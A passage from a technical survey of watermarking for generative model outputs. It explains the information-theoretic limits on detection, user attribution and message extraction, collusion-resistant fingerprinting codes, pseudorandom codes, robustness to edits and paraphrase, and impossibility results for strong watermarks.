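Chang, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel*, encoded a message in robot movement by giving each possible symbol its own noise pattern. The detector picks the pattern that best fits the movement. Four real robots, each sending 2 bits, together delivered an 8-bit message in 10 seconds. That is 0.2 bits per second for each robot, or 0.004 bits per command. At this rate, one robot would need 100 seconds to send a 20-bit number.

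The detector would also have to read ten symbols in a row correctly. It read all 80 symbols correctly across 20 trials, but a sample that small is compatible with an accuracy of 95.5%. At that accuracy, it would read ten in a row correctly only 63% of the time. The detector also needed the message's starting point.

Chang and colleagues found that marking had no measurable effect on performance in three simulated tasks. In simulated football, marking players that normally move without random noise lowered the scoring rate from 1.00 to 0.90. Plain noise of the same strength lowered it to 0.88, so the loss came from the randomness, not the message.

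How well the mark survives depends on how much noise the task tolerates. In a simulated navigation task, Chang and colleagues added noise five times as strong as the mark. The detector then read 16.5% of messages correctly, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, while the robot's average distance from its goal grew by only 0.5%. The noise pushed the robot equally in all directions, so it averaged out. When Amir and colleagues tested a robot that balances a pole, however, even modest noise ruined both the balancing and the mark.

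## The different costs of detecting, naming a user and reading a message

Rahaman and colleagues often found a mark in altered agent logs but could not identify its owner. Text can have the same problem, since a passage can be long enough to show that a model wrote it but too short to show who asked for it. Li and colleagues arrange the possible tasks in what they call a forensic ladder. Detection establishes that a text is marked, attribution identifies which of N users produced it, extraction recovers the message it carries, and localization finds the part that holds the mark.

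### What each token reveals

Let S be the secret that the mark carries, such as a user number, and let Xₜ be the token at position t. Li and colleagues define

ν(t) = I(S; Xₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁)

This is how much token t reduces the uncertainty about S for a detector that already has the earlier tokens and the list of users' keys. Added up over all tokens, these reductions equal the total information the text contains about S. By Fano's inequality, reliably naming one of N equally likely users requires nearly log N of this information.

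In the smallest example, there are two users and every text consists of two bits. The first user's texts are 00 or 11, and the second user's are 01 or 10. The first bit reveals nothing about the user, because both users start with 0 as often as with 1. The two bits together identify the user, so ν(1) is 0 and ν(2) is 1 bit. Yet an outsider who sees texts from both users finds all four pairs equally common and cannot detect a mark. Conversely, if a company used the same green list for every customer, its mark would be easy to detect but would reveal nothing about the customer. Detection therefore depends on how far marked text is from unmarked text, and only naming a user and reading a message depend on ν.

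### When the mark has a distortion budget

If the mark may shift each next-token distribution by a KL divergence of at most Δ, evidence that the text is marked grows by up to Δ per token. Detection therefore takes about 1/Δ tokens, times a factor that depends on the permitted error rates. In the green-list example where 80% of marked tokens are green, Δ is 0.28 bits. Reaching a false-positive rate of one in a hundred then takes about 24 tokens, and reaching one in a million takes about 72.

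For attribution, the first step is to show that ν(t) cannot exceed Δ. Mutual information is the average divergence between each user's token distribution and the mixture of all users' distributions. No other reference point gives a smaller average. Measuring from the model's natural distribution can therefore only give a larger number, and the budget limits that number to Δ. A text of n tokens contains at most nΔ bits about the user, and Fano's inequality gives

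probability of naming the wrong user ≥ 1 − (nΔ + 1)/log₂ N

Attribution with an error rate near zero takes at least about (log₂ N)/Δ tokens, or 107 for a billion users in the green-list example. With 54 tokens, a test with a false-positive rate of about 1% catches about 99% of marked texts, but any method of attribution will be wrong at least 46% of the time. Each doubling of the number of users adds 3.6 tokens to the minimum for attribution but none to the number needed for detection, provided that all the users' marks share a feature the detector can look for.

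This limit does not apply to a strong mark concentrated in a few places. For example, two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can encode any of 2.5 billion user numbers. But readers would notice two meaningless tokens, and a single deletion would remove them.

Li and colleagues compared detection with attribution by simulating sequences of zeros and ones. Each user has a secret code, and wherever the code has a one, the program raises the chance of a 1 in the sequence from 50% to 58%. The surplus of ones is enough to detect the mark, but identifying the user depends on the positions of the extra ones. With 4,096 users and 1,400 symbols, the detector detected 99% of marked sequences, but attribution was correct only 28% of the time. A sequence of that length supplies about 6.5 of the 12 bits needed to identify a user. At 2,200 symbols, attribution accuracy was still only 55%. Going from 64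 users to 4,096 doubled the length needed for attribution but did not change the length needed for detection.

They also ran the green-list method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a quarter of the vocabulary on each list. Tokens were green 62% of the time under the right user's key and 25% under anyone else's. Detection was nearly certain after about 28 tokens, however many users there were. Identifying the right user half the time took 16 tokens with 256 users and 61 tokens with 268 million, an increase of 2.3 tokens each time the number of users doubled. The theory predicts the same figure, because the divergence between 62% and 25% green is 0.44 bits per token, and 1/0.44 is 2.3. With a million users, a text of 28 to 43 tokens can be detected almost certainly, but the best guess at the user is wrong more often than right. Even at 43 tokens the guess is right only half the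 time, which is far too unreliable to support an accusation.

### False matches among a billion users

If each user has a separate key and the marks have nothing in common, the detector has to try every key, and each try is another chance to name an innocent person. With a z-score threshold of 4, a detector that compares one human-written text with a billion users' green lists will find about 32,000 matches by chance. To keep the total chance of a false match at 1%, the chance of falsely matching each user must be only one in 100 billion, which requires a threshold of about 6.7.

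Li and colleagues prove how much text this standard requires when the mark preserves the model's output distribution. The limit is then h, the entropy per token, instead of Δ. Their decoder comes close to this limit:

1. Each user's key is a long series of random numbers. Each number decides one token, so the key and the prompt together determine the whole text.
2. The detector checks every user's key and keeps those that reproduce the text exactly.
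3. It calculates p, the probability that the model would write this text without a mark. This is also the chance that an innocent user's random key reproduces it.
4. It names a user only if p is below δ/N.

The detector then names any given innocent user with a probability of at most δ/N, and any innocent user at all with a probability of at most δ. A typical text of n tokens has a p of about e^(−nh), so it passes the last step once n exceeds

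log(N/δ)/h

with natural logarithms and h in nats. For very large N, no method can do much better, because Fano's inequality requires about log N/h tokens in any case.

For a billion users and δ = 0.01, log(N/δ) is 25.3 nats. The table gives the number of tokens needed at four levels of entropy. Li and colleagues measured the first two for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the third is roughly the upper limit for the Qwen3-8B news texts in the ArcMark tests.

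| Entropy per token | Marked or not, one false alarm in a million | One of a billion users, δ = 1% | One of a billion users, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 nats | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 2.3 nats | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| 1.4 nats | 10 | 18 | 25 |
| 0.1 nats | 138 | 253 | 345 |

A δ of 1% is too high for wide use, because a company that checks 10,000 texts a year could falsely name up to 100 people. Lowering δ to one in a million requires only about a third more text.

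These lengths are much shorter than ArcMark's, which needed 100 to 300 tokens for 16 bits. Much of the difference comes from the decoder having the model's exact probabilities, which in practice requires the prompt. In the two-token example of Gilani and colleagues, a detector without those probabilities gets only 0.28 bits from each token instead of 1, so it needs 3.6 times as much text. The decoder also has to search through all N keys.

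Above all, the text must be unedited and exactly aligned with the key. If someone changes one word, no key reproduces the text, so the detector identifies no user. Li and colleagues say the sharpest question their framework leaves open is whether a decoder that tolerates edits can achieve the same rate.

The formula also assumes that h is a steady rate, which isn't true of every source. For example, a source might produce a string of all zeros half of the time and a string of fair coin tosses the other half. It averages half a bit per symbol, but a string of zeros never identifies anyone, however long it is, so every method of attribution fails at least about half of the time.

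A simpler decoder would skip the last two steps and name any user whose key reproduces the text. If tokens are independent, the average number of innocent users who match is

(N − 1)e^(−nr₂), where r₂ = −log Σ p(x)², summed over all tokens x

Collision entropy, r₂, is never larger than h, because the most predictable texts produce a disproportionate share of accidental matches. The threshold in the last step excludes those texts. Without the threshold, the same guarantee takes h/r₂ times as many tokens. Li and colleagues measured this ratio as 1.61 for GPT-2, 1.60 for Pythia-410M and 1.57 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so GPT-2 needs 11 tokens instead of 7.

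They calculated these lengths from measured entropies and did not run trials with a billion keys. The three models are also small and old; the newest is from 2024. The ratio may well be higher for models whose token probabilities are more lopsided. It is 2.8 when one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each. In a simulation with an artificial source and up to 4.3 billion users, the simpler decoder exceeded the permitted rate of false matches by a factor of 10 to 10,000. The decoder with the threshold never exceeded 11% of the permitted rate.

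### The lowest possible error

He and colleagues give an exact minimum that holds for texts of any length and any distribution. If the marked model writes text x with probability P(x), there are m possible messages, and α is the permitted false-alarm rate, the lowest error that any scheme can achieve is

Σ max(P(x) − α/m, 0), summed over all texts x

With one message, this is the same limit as for yes-or-no detection. With m messages, the keys under which the detector may accept a text are divided among them, so each message's share is α/m on average. This argument relies on the secrecy condition that the keys have the same distribution whichever message the model sends.

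For K equally likely texts, the formula reduces to 1 − αK/m, which gives the minimum of 50 bits for a billion messages and one false alarm in a million. When the texts are not equally likely, an average of 50 bits may not be enough. For example, a model might give the same stock refusal half the time and otherwise pick one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely answers. Its output has 51 bits of entropy, but the refusal can hardly ever carry a message, so the lowest possible error is 50%.

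The level α/m corresponds to δ/N in the decoder of Li and colleagues. A text whose probability is above this level is too predictable to identify a user reliably. Their decoder does not decode any such texts, while an optimal scheme can still decode a fraction of them.

Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026) found in *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* that the scheme proposed in *Distributional Information Embedding* for texts of limited length does not always reach this minimum. Their counterexample has three possible outputs with probabilities of 1%, 4% and 95%, two messages, and a false-alarm rate of 99%. The formula gives a minimum error of 45.5%, which the earlier scheme cannot reach. A later scheme by He and colleagues reaches the minimum with a decoder that makes some choices at random, while Huang and colleagues reach it with two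 constructions whose decoders make no random choices.

The formula is therefore correct, but these constructions are far from practical. Even the smaller key set in Huang and colleagues' constructions has more than 10¹²⁰⁰ possible keys for a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 and an eight-bit message. None of these optimality results covers edited text.

### Longer messages and marked passages

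An ℓ-bit message needs as much text as a user number that distinguishes 2^ℓ people, because both pick out one of 2^ℓ possibilities. If a mark carries both, their bits add up, and Li and colleagues prove that the total cannot exceed about nΔ. At 0.28 bits per token, a company that wants a 30-bit user number and a 32-bit time stamp needs at least 220 tokens, about twice as many as for the user number alone.

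Trying a billion keys is computationally feasible, but trying every possible value of a 62-bit payload would mean testing 4.6 × 10¹⁸ of them. Nobody has yet shown that a fast decoder can read long messages at the rate that entropy allows.

If other evidence already points to one user, the detector has to check only that user's key, which may require less text than checking every user's key. Li and colleagues suggest that the required length might not grow with the number of users, but they have not proved this.

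Locating the mark depends on how the information is spread over the content. In a green-list text, every token is slightly more likely to be green, so no single token is the mark. Li and colleagues compare asking which tokens are marked to asking which molecules of a warm gas carry its temperature.

Suppose a mark is added to a finished file by altering certain places, and someone keeps one excerpt of length w and discards the rest. If the excerpt contains none of the altered places, it is identical to unmarked content, and no detector can do better than chance. To survive in every possible excerpt, the mark must therefore alter at least one place in each, which takes about n/w places in a file of length n. For example, a 1,000-sample file needs at least 50 altered places for the mark to survive in every 20-sample excerpt.

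Locating an excerpt in the original takes further information, because there are about n/w possible positions. This requires wΔ to be at least about log(n/w). At 0.28 bits per token, an excerpt from a 10,000-token document would have to be at least about 30 tokens long. The proof assumes that different passages are statistically independent, which they are not in real prose.

Li and colleagues classified twenty published marks and found that nearly all of them spread over the whole text, image or recording. Two image marks, SEAL and EditGuard, can still show which part carries the mark, as AudioSeal does, because their detectors score each region separately. The usual green-list detector produces one count for the whole text. It could instead search a long document for one marked paragraph by scoring a sliding window, but testing 10,000 starting points creates 10,000 chances of a false alarm.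 Keeping the overall false-alarm rate the same takes up to 13 bits of extra evidence, or 48 tokens at 0.28 bits each.

### Users who pool their texts

People with separate accounts can write a document together and take sentences from each other's outputs. If the mark contains ordinary user numbers, the combined text can incriminate someone else. Suppose users 01 and 10 combine their texts, and the detector reads the first bit from user 01's sentences and the second bit from user 10's. The result is 00, which is another user's number.

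*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) avoids this with fingerprinting codes, which Boneh and Shaw defined in 1998. The standard example is a film distributor that sends each reviewer an advance copy containing a different codeword, with one letter hidden in each scene. Reviewers who collude can take each scene from any of their copies, but where all their copies have the same letter, the leaked film must have it too. If there are at most c colluders, the distributor can use the code to identify at least one of them and will almost never accuse an innocent reviewer. The code can't guarantee that the distributor will identify them all, because the group can leak one member's copy unchanged.

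This protection requires much longer codewords. The best known code, by Gábor Tardos, has a length proportional to c² log N. The length grows with c² because each of c colluders supplies only about 1/c of the leaked copy. This weakens the correlation between the copy and any one colluder's codeword by a factor of c, and the evidence per letter depends on the square of that correlation.

Cohen and colleagues give the length as 100c² ln(N)λ, where the security parameter λ determines how rare tracing errors are. Even without λ, tracing one user among a billion takes about 8,300 bits if two users collude and 207,000 if ten do, compared with 30 bits if the user acts alone. At 0.28 bits per token, 8,300 bits would take about 30,000 tokens, the length of a short book.

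Their scheme builds on any suitable zero-bit mark:

1. The company assigns every user a codeword of L bits and creates two keys for each position, one for 0 and one for 1.
2. The program generates text in blocks, each with enough entropy to hold a yes-or-no mark.
3. For each block, it picks a position at random and marks the block with the key for the user's bit at that position.
4. The detector tries all 2L keys on the text. Each key that finds its mark reveals one bit of the codeword.
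5. The tracing program compares the recovered bits with every user's codeword.

One surviving block is enough to show that the text is marked, so adding tracing does not make detection harder. Detection is also much faster than with a separate key for every user, because the number of keys grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. Tracing colluders still requires a comparison with each user in turn.

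Tracing takes a lot of text because blocks fill positions at random, so some positions come up repeatedly while others are still missing. For a 30-bit number and no collusion, about 240 blocks are enough to fill every position with 99% probability, which would be 12,000 tokens at 50 tokens per block. Since the last few positions take the most text to fill, Cohen and colleagues use a longer code, by Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery, that still works when half of the positions are missing. Filling half of L positions takes only about 0.7L blocks. The number of blocks needed for tracing then grows as c² log² c · log N · λ. This is an improvement for large λ, but the code's constants are so large that we can infer little from the result about texts of ordinary length.

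The guarantee covers people who use a chatbot normally, refining their prompts and combining parts of several answers. Earlier proofs covered only one response to one prompt, and Cohen and colleagues show that such a guarantee can fail over a longer conversation. In their artificial counterexample, a program leaves its reply unmarked whenever the prompt contains a mark. The mark in each first reply is well protected, but a user who pastes that reply into the next prompt gets unmarked text.

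The main proof by Cohen and colleagues requires the underlying mark to be undetectable, meaning that no efficient test can tell marked output from unmarked output without the key, even after many queries. If colluders could recognise which blocks shared a key, they could choose blocks that all carried the same few positions of the codeword, leaving the tracer with almost no information to identify them. The green-list and Gumbel methods are not undetectable in this sense. For such marks, Cohen and colleagues can guarantee tracing only if the final document contains nearly all the text that the colluders obtained from the model. They believe that full undetectability may be unnecessary in practice, but they have no proof.

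## How editing wears a mark away

Most of the text lengths in the previous section assume that nobody has changed the text. Editing increases the length needed. If we model the mark as a string of coded bits, and editing flips each one with probability p, the payload capacity is 1 − h₂(p) bits per coded bit, as for seed-based image marks.

Yes-or-no detection also gets harder. A detector that knows the original string can count how many of the n coded bits still match. Half would match by chance, and the marked string scores on average

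z = (1 − 2p)√n

standard deviations above that. The length needed for a given score therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2p)². Capacity shrinks at the same rate when p is close to a half.

| Coded bits flipped | Coded bits for a 30-bit user number | Coded bits for an average z of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 16 |
| 10% | 57 | 25 |
| 20% | 108 | 45 |
| 30% | 253 | 100 |
| 40% | 1,033 | 400 |
| 45% | 4,152 | 1,600 |
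| 49% | 104,000 | 40,000 |

The middle column is a minimum that only ideal codes of great length approach.

An editor without the key picks a replacement word with the same bit about half the time, so replacing 40% of the words flips only about 20% of the bits. When errors have independent causes, the combined value of 1 − 2p is the product of the values for each cause, where p is the fraction of bits flipped. If generating the text gets 20% of the bits wrong and editing flips 10%, the product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so 26% of the bits end up wrong.

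### A code that looks like noise

A detector can know the exact string if the marker uses the same one every time. But then the first word of every reply leans the same way, and so does the second, which outsiders can notice. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, use a fresh string for each text instead. All the strings share a hidden pattern that only the key reveals:

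1. The key is a list of parity checks. Each check names a few positions, such as 12, 305 and 871, where a codeword must have an even number of ones.
2. For each new text, the program draws a random string that passes every check.
3. It flips a small share of the bits at random, then applies a fixed mask that reverses the bits at certain positions.
4. The model uses the result in place of the random numbers that normally decide its choice of words.
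5. The detector reads the bits back from the text, removes the mask and counts the checks that pass. Unmarked text passes about half of them.

The random flips in step 3 hide the checks from outsiders. Without the flips, an outsider with enough codewords could find the checks by solving linear equations. The flips turn this into a problem called learning parity with noise, which cryptographers know no fast method for solving. The mask keeps an editor's changes from depending on the checks and stops a string of zeros from passing all of them.

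For step 4, suppose the model writes in bits and gives the next bit a 30% chance of being 1. If the code bit is 0, the program writes 0. If the code bit is 1, it writes 1 60% of the time. Code bits are 0 and 1 equally often, so a 1 still appears 30% of the time, and the text matches the code 80% of the time. If the model gives 1 only a 3% chance, the text matches the code 53% of the time. Predictable text therefore uses up most of the code's tolerance for errors before anybody edits it.

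Under a single key, this mark changes the model's distribution, as Kim and colleagues proved any mark that carries a payload must. But no efficient test can find the change without the key, which is the sense of "undetectable" that Cohen and colleagues' tracing scheme requires.

The number of positions in each check, t, matters a great deal. If a share p of the bits is wrong, a check passes with probability

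½ + ½(1 − 2p)^t

When 20% of the bits are wrong, checks on three positions pass 60.8% of the time and checks on ten positions pass 50.3% of the time. Short checks tolerate more errors but are easier to guess. Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song built an image mark on this code, and its most robust version uses checks on three positions. Christ, Golowich and colleagues point out in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) that an attacker can recover that version's key by trying every set of three positions. The mark has 16,384 coded bits, so there are about 730 billion sets, few enough for modern computers to try.

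To carry a message, Christ and Gunn use the code to send a short random seed. The seed generates a stream of random-looking bits that disguises the message, which is encoded with an ordinary error-correcting code. A long message then takes up little more room than it would with the ordinary code alone.

### Where every detector fails

The lengths in the table become infinite at 50%. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, prove that no scheme can get past this point. If each symbol can take q values, the limit is a share of 1 − 1/q, which is half for bits and three quarters for a four-letter alphabet. The proof considers an attacker who ignores the marked string:

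1. The attacker replaces every symbol with a random one. By chance, about 1/q of them stay the same, so the share that changes is close to 1 − 1/q.
2. The result is a random string that has nothing to do with the key.
3. A detector that tolerates slightly more than this share of changes has to flag the string.
4. A sound detector almost never flags a string that somebody chose without the key, so it must not flag this one.

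No detector can meet both requirements, and accepting more false positives barely helps. Even a detector that wrongly flags half of all random strings misses about half of marked strings after this attack.

Francati and colleagues also give a simple scheme that gets as close to the limit as desired. The key is a random string, and the marker outputs that string. The detector flags any text that differs from the key in less than a set share of positions, with the threshold slightly below 1 − 1/q. A long, unrelated random string almost always differs in more positions than that, so it is almost never flagged. This scheme is useless in practice because its output is always the same, but for bits, Christ and Gunn's code also tolerates any fixed error rate below a half.

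The theorem does not account for quality. Its attack turns an essay into random characters, which would be worthless to the attacker. The theorem also measures editing by the number of coded symbols changed, which can be very different from the amount of visible editing.

For text, 1 − 1/q can greatly overstate how much editing a mark can survive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is 99.998%. In *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass give the example of a model that writes a long series of words, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. By changing at most half of the words, an editor can reach at least half of all possible series. Either some of these are unmarked, and the editor can remove the mark, or the detector flags at least half of all random series. The limit is one half because the model has only two options at each step, however large its vocabulary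 is.

### A narrow crop

Francati and colleagues tested the image mark by Gunn, Zhao and Song in Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator. The mark is seed-based, meaning that the code sets the signs of the 16,384 random numbers the generator starts from. The detector works backwards from the picture to estimate these numbers, then compares their signs with the code.

| Edit | Signs wrong before error correction |
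|---|---|
| None | about 10% |
| Shrinking and enlarging again | 12.1% |
| Cropping, with a black border in place of the lost strip | 16.7% |
| Noise, blur, and changes of colour or contrast | at most 26% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 32% |
| Heavy WebP compression | 34% |
| Cropping a narrow border and enlarging to the original size | about 50% |

The mark survived noise, blur, colour changes and compression, even when these visibly damaged the picture. After cropping and enlargement, the detector failed in all of the more than 1,000 cases, although the pictures looked almost the same.

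Francati and colleagues present this as a practical example of their theoretical limit, but their other measurements suggest that the mark was displaced rather than erased. Enlarging the picture moves most of its details to different positions on the grid, so the detector compares signs with the wrong part of the code. Cropping left only 16.7% of the signs wrong when the rest of the picture stayed in place, and resizing alone left 12.1% wrong. A detector that guessed the crop and reversed it, which the experiment did not include, would therefore probably find few enough errors to correct. Trying a million combinations of crop and scale would require about 20 bits of extra evidence, which 16,384 signs could easily supply. Computing time is the harder problem, because the detector would have to estimate all the numbers again for each combination.

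Some of the signal remained even without realignment. In one picture that Francati and colleagues analysed, 48.07% of the signs were wrong. That is 4.9 standard deviations below the 50% expected by chance, so a detector with the exact codeword could have found the mark. But a check on three positions would pass 50.003% of the time, which is too close to 50% to distinguish from chance.

### When words go missing

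Adding or removing a word shifts the rest of the text out of alignment with the detector. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 coded bits in fixed positions and an editor deletes the 100th. The 900 bits after it all move up one place, and about half of them no longer match, so one deletion does about as much damage as flipping 450 bits.

Edit distance is a fairer measure of such changes. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another, so the deletion above counts as one. A detector with access to the original string can search for the best alignment, but a detector for a pseudorandom code has only the checks. Ordinary codes often restore alignment with regular markers that show where each block begins, but such markers would reveal a pseudorandom code, whose strings have to look random.

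Christ and Gunn replace each coded bit with a long block of random bits, most of which match it. The blocks still look random, because a random block usually has slightly more of one value than the other. If deletions fall at random, every block loses about the same share, so the detector can cut the remaining string into equal blocks and take the majority in each. Many of the results will be wrong, but the underlying code can correct these errors.

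This method tolerates random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%. However, the length of each block must far exceed the number of blocks, so 1,000 coded bits become far more than a million. The guarantee also does not cover an editor who removes one long passage. And it assumes that the mismatches from step 4 are independent, which is unrealistic because earlier words strongly influence later ones.

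*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks for Language Models* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) drops the assumption that edits are random. Its code survives edits to a fixed share of the symbols, even if an adversary chooses the edits. Each symbol refers to the same position in a hidden codeword wherever it appears in the text, so inserting or deleting one symbol does not disturb the others. But the code needs a very large alphabet, and the model needs enough entropy at each step to choose among all those symbols. Christ and colleagues object that real text has only about one bit of entropy per word.

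Their own code works with bits:

1. The program picks a random polynomial and calculates its values at many points. This is a Reed–Solomon code, a standard type in which a small share of the values is enough to reconstruct the whole polynomial.
2. The key shuffles the order of the points and relabels the values at each one. The program then replaces some values with random ones.
3. The program picks points at random and writes each one, along with its value, as a short string of bits.
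4. The detector looks at every short stretch of the edited text and lists all the pairs of point and value that a few edits could have turned into it. It then searches for a polynomial that fits unusually many of the pairs.

The code survives some fixed share of edits, even when an adversary with the detection key chooses them. Its secrecy depends on a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture, which holds that the shuffled and noisy codewords look random to any efficient test. Christ and colleagues show that shuffling, relabelling and noise are all necessary, because omitting any one of them allows an attack on some codes. Cryptographers are still assessing the scheme's strength, for example in *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed--Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (2026).

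The share of edits that a mark is guaranteed to survive falls steeply as text becomes more predictable. It shrinks roughly as α⁷, where α is the average entropy per token, so halving the entropy cuts it by a factor of about 128. Mazor and colleagues adapt the code to large vocabularies and instead measure entropy by the share of tokens that have at least one bit of it. Halving that share cuts the guaranteed tolerance by a factor of about 16. Neither result includes the constants needed to calculate a percentage for a real essay, but Mazor and colleagues describe the tolerated share as very small.

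*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) develops codes that use small alphabets and carry a large payload for their length. The codes let anyone add a mark without giving them the ability to detect one. The paper still calls the theory of edit errors "far from satisfactory".

### Rewording and the claimed trilemma

*Catch-22* (Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) measures how quickly editing weakens different kinds of marks. For marks that favour certain tokens, the usable KL divergence shrinks with the square of the share of tokens that survive. In the green-list example, 80% of marked tokens are green, compared with 50% in other text, a surplus of 30 percentage points. Replacing half of the tokens at random halves the surplus to 15 points. Because the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the surplus, it falls to about a quarter, from 0.28 to 0.07 bits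 per token. Reaching a false-positive rate of one in a million then takes about 300 tokens instead of 72.

That calculation assumes that each token's list stays the same when its neighbours change. In the method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the preceding token determines the list, so a token counts as evidence only if both it and its predecessor survive. Replacing half the tokens then leaves a quarter of the surplus, and detection takes about 1,200 tokens.

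Measured results are of the same order of magnitude. *Reliability of Watermarks for LLMs* (2023) reports that after people thoroughly paraphrased marked text, detecting the mark took 800 tokens on average at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Milder changes do less harm. Most of ArcMark's messages survived when a program translated 30% of the sentences into another language and back.

Sentence-level marks are designed to survive rewording. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) describes the usual method. A neural network represents the meaning of each sentence as a point in a space, and a key divides the space into green and red regions. The model rewrites each sentence until its meaning falls in a green region or the model runs out of tries. Replacing every word but keeping the meaning will often leave the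 sentence in the same region. According to Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay, such a mark weakens as more sentences change region.

However, each sentence supplies little evidence. If half of the space is green, a green sentence supplies at most one bit of evidence, so a false-positive rate of one in a million requires about 20 sentences, or 500 tokens at 25 tokens per sentence. If rewording moves 10% of the sentences to the other colour, the same rate requires about 38 sentences, or 950 tokens. A token-level mark needs far fewer tokens in unedited text. But if the rewording replaces 90% of the tokens, the token-level mark in the example needs about 7,700 tokens, even when the lists do not depend on neighbouring words.

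Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay therefore suggest choosing the type of mark according to how much editing the designer expects. In their paraphrasing tests on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, this rule achieved the best combined score for detection and stealth among eight families of watermark. But an attacker who knows which type was chosen can use the kind of editing that weakens it most.

They also conclude that no mark can be fully robust, stealthy and reliably verifiable at once. The conflict is real for marks that shift the model's probabilities, because a larger shift survives more editing but is easier for outsiders to notice.

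Distribution-preserving marks follow this pattern less closely. *Catch-22* assigns them zero statistical drift, meaning that an observer without the key sees no difference from ordinary text. The key holder can still detect the mark by measuring how well the text fits the key. With the Gumbel method and two equally likely tokens, this fit supplies 0.28 bits of evidence per token despite the zero drift, though editing reduces that evidence.

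An observer can still detect the Gumbel method's mark from repeated replies, but pseudorandom codes avoid this weakness. If their cryptographic assumptions are correct, an outsider with limited computing power cannot detect the mark after any realistic number of queries, while the key holder can still verify it after a fixed share of errors. All three properties can therefore hold together against such an outsider. The trilemma may still hold for an observer with unlimited computing power, and Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay describe their bounds as information-theoretic.

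Having all three requires longer text. With 20% of the coded bits wrong, a detector that knows the exact string needs 45 coded bits to reach an average z of 4. A detector with three-position checks needs about 340 checks, and one with ten-position checks, which are far harder to guess, needs about 440,000. The number of independent checks cannot exceed the number of coded bits, so at one coded bit per word, the ten-position version would need at least about 440,000 words, the length of several novels.

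## Attackers who can tell whether quality has survived

The limits in the previous section count changed symbols. But a student who hands in a machine's essay doesn't mind how many words change, as long as the essay still gets the same grade. Zhang and colleagues build their definition of a strong watermark on this aim. They assume a quality function Q that scores any response y to a prompt x between 0 and 1. An attacker who receives a marked response y succeeds by producing another response y′ that the detector does not flag and that is at least as good:

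Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)

The new response need not mean the same as the old one. If the prompt asks for a story, the hero can get a new name and the plot a new ending. Zhang and colleagues prove that no strong mark exists if attackers have two abilities:

- They can judge how well a response suits the prompt, at least up to the standard of the marked model's own work.
- They can make small random changes that preserve quality with some fixed probability, which may be well below one. Chains of such changes must also connect every good response to every other without passing through a bad one.

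The attacker does not need to know the key or the marking method. The theorem holds even if the detector can see the original prompt and the marker can alter the model's internals.

### Why a long walk loses the mark

The good responses to a prompt form a network, with a link wherever one small change turns one response into another. An attacker who keeps making random changes, and discards any that push the quality below that of the original, takes a random walk on this network. After enough steps, the response has almost nothing to do with the marked original, apart from being at least as good, just as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards has nothing to do with its starting order. The prompt and the attacker's way of making changes determine the network, and the marker chose the key independently of both, so the final response is almost independent of the key.

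Let ε be the detector's highest false-positive rate for any response that somebody wrote without the key, such as a human essay. The end of the walk is in nearly the same position, so the detector can flag it hardly more often than that. If the walk ends within a distance d of its long-run distribution, the attacker escapes detection with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)(1 − d)

If ε is one in a million and d is 1%, the detector catches about 1% of these responses. To catch 90% of them, it would also have to flag about 89% of equally good responses that did not come from the marked model.

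The main theorem guarantees only about half this success rate, or 45% when ε is 10%. It assumes connecting paths only among responses at or above the marked model's median quality, so it does not cover marked responses below the median. Extending the assumption to lower-quality responses brings the guarantee close to 1 − ε.

How long the walk has to be is a separate matter. Up to a constant factor, the number of steps is at most

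log(1/(πd)) / (1 − g)

where π is the long-run probability of the rarest good response, and g measures, from 0 to 1, how much the walk remembers from one step to the next. With 2⁵⁰⁰ equally likely good responses and d at 1%, the logarithm is about 351. That gives about 35,000 steps if g is 0.99 and 3.5 million if g is 0.9999. Nobody can calculate g for real text, because the map is far too large.

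If a prompt has only one good response, the attacker has nowhere to walk, but the marker has no room for a mark either.

### What quality leaves free

The theorem can also be understood in terms of information. The prompt and the standard of quality fix some features of a response and leave others free. A key cannot influence the fixed features without lowering quality, so the mark must be in the free ones. If an attacker redraws all the free features independently of their old values, the mutual information between the key and the result is zero, so the mark has no capacity and no detector can do better than chance.

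Computer code is a clear example, because what matters most about a program is what it does. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) hide a 24-bit number in finished programs through the style of variable names and the choice between equivalent expressions, such as "a < b" and "b > a". They prove that if a rewriter's output depends only on what the program does, the detector does no better than guessing, recovering the right number about once in 2²⁴ tries. The proof does not cover marks that a model adds while writing the code, since those may also affect how the program works.

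Many attackers can redraw only some of the free features. A paraphraser, for instance, changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Ai and He (2026), in *PASA*, sort texts into classes of equal meaning and let the attacker replace a text with any other in its class. If the false-positive rate may not exceed α, the lowest possible rate of missed marks is

Σ max(P(k) − α, 0), summed over all classes k

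where P(k) is the probability that the marked model writes a text in class k. This is the limit of He and colleagues for unedited text, with classes in place of single texts. If all good responses belong to one class, the miss rate is 1 − α, which matches Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. With 1,000 equally likely classes and α at one in a million, it is still 99.9%. It reaches zero only with a million classes, so the model needs about 20 bits of choice in what it says, not just in how it says it.

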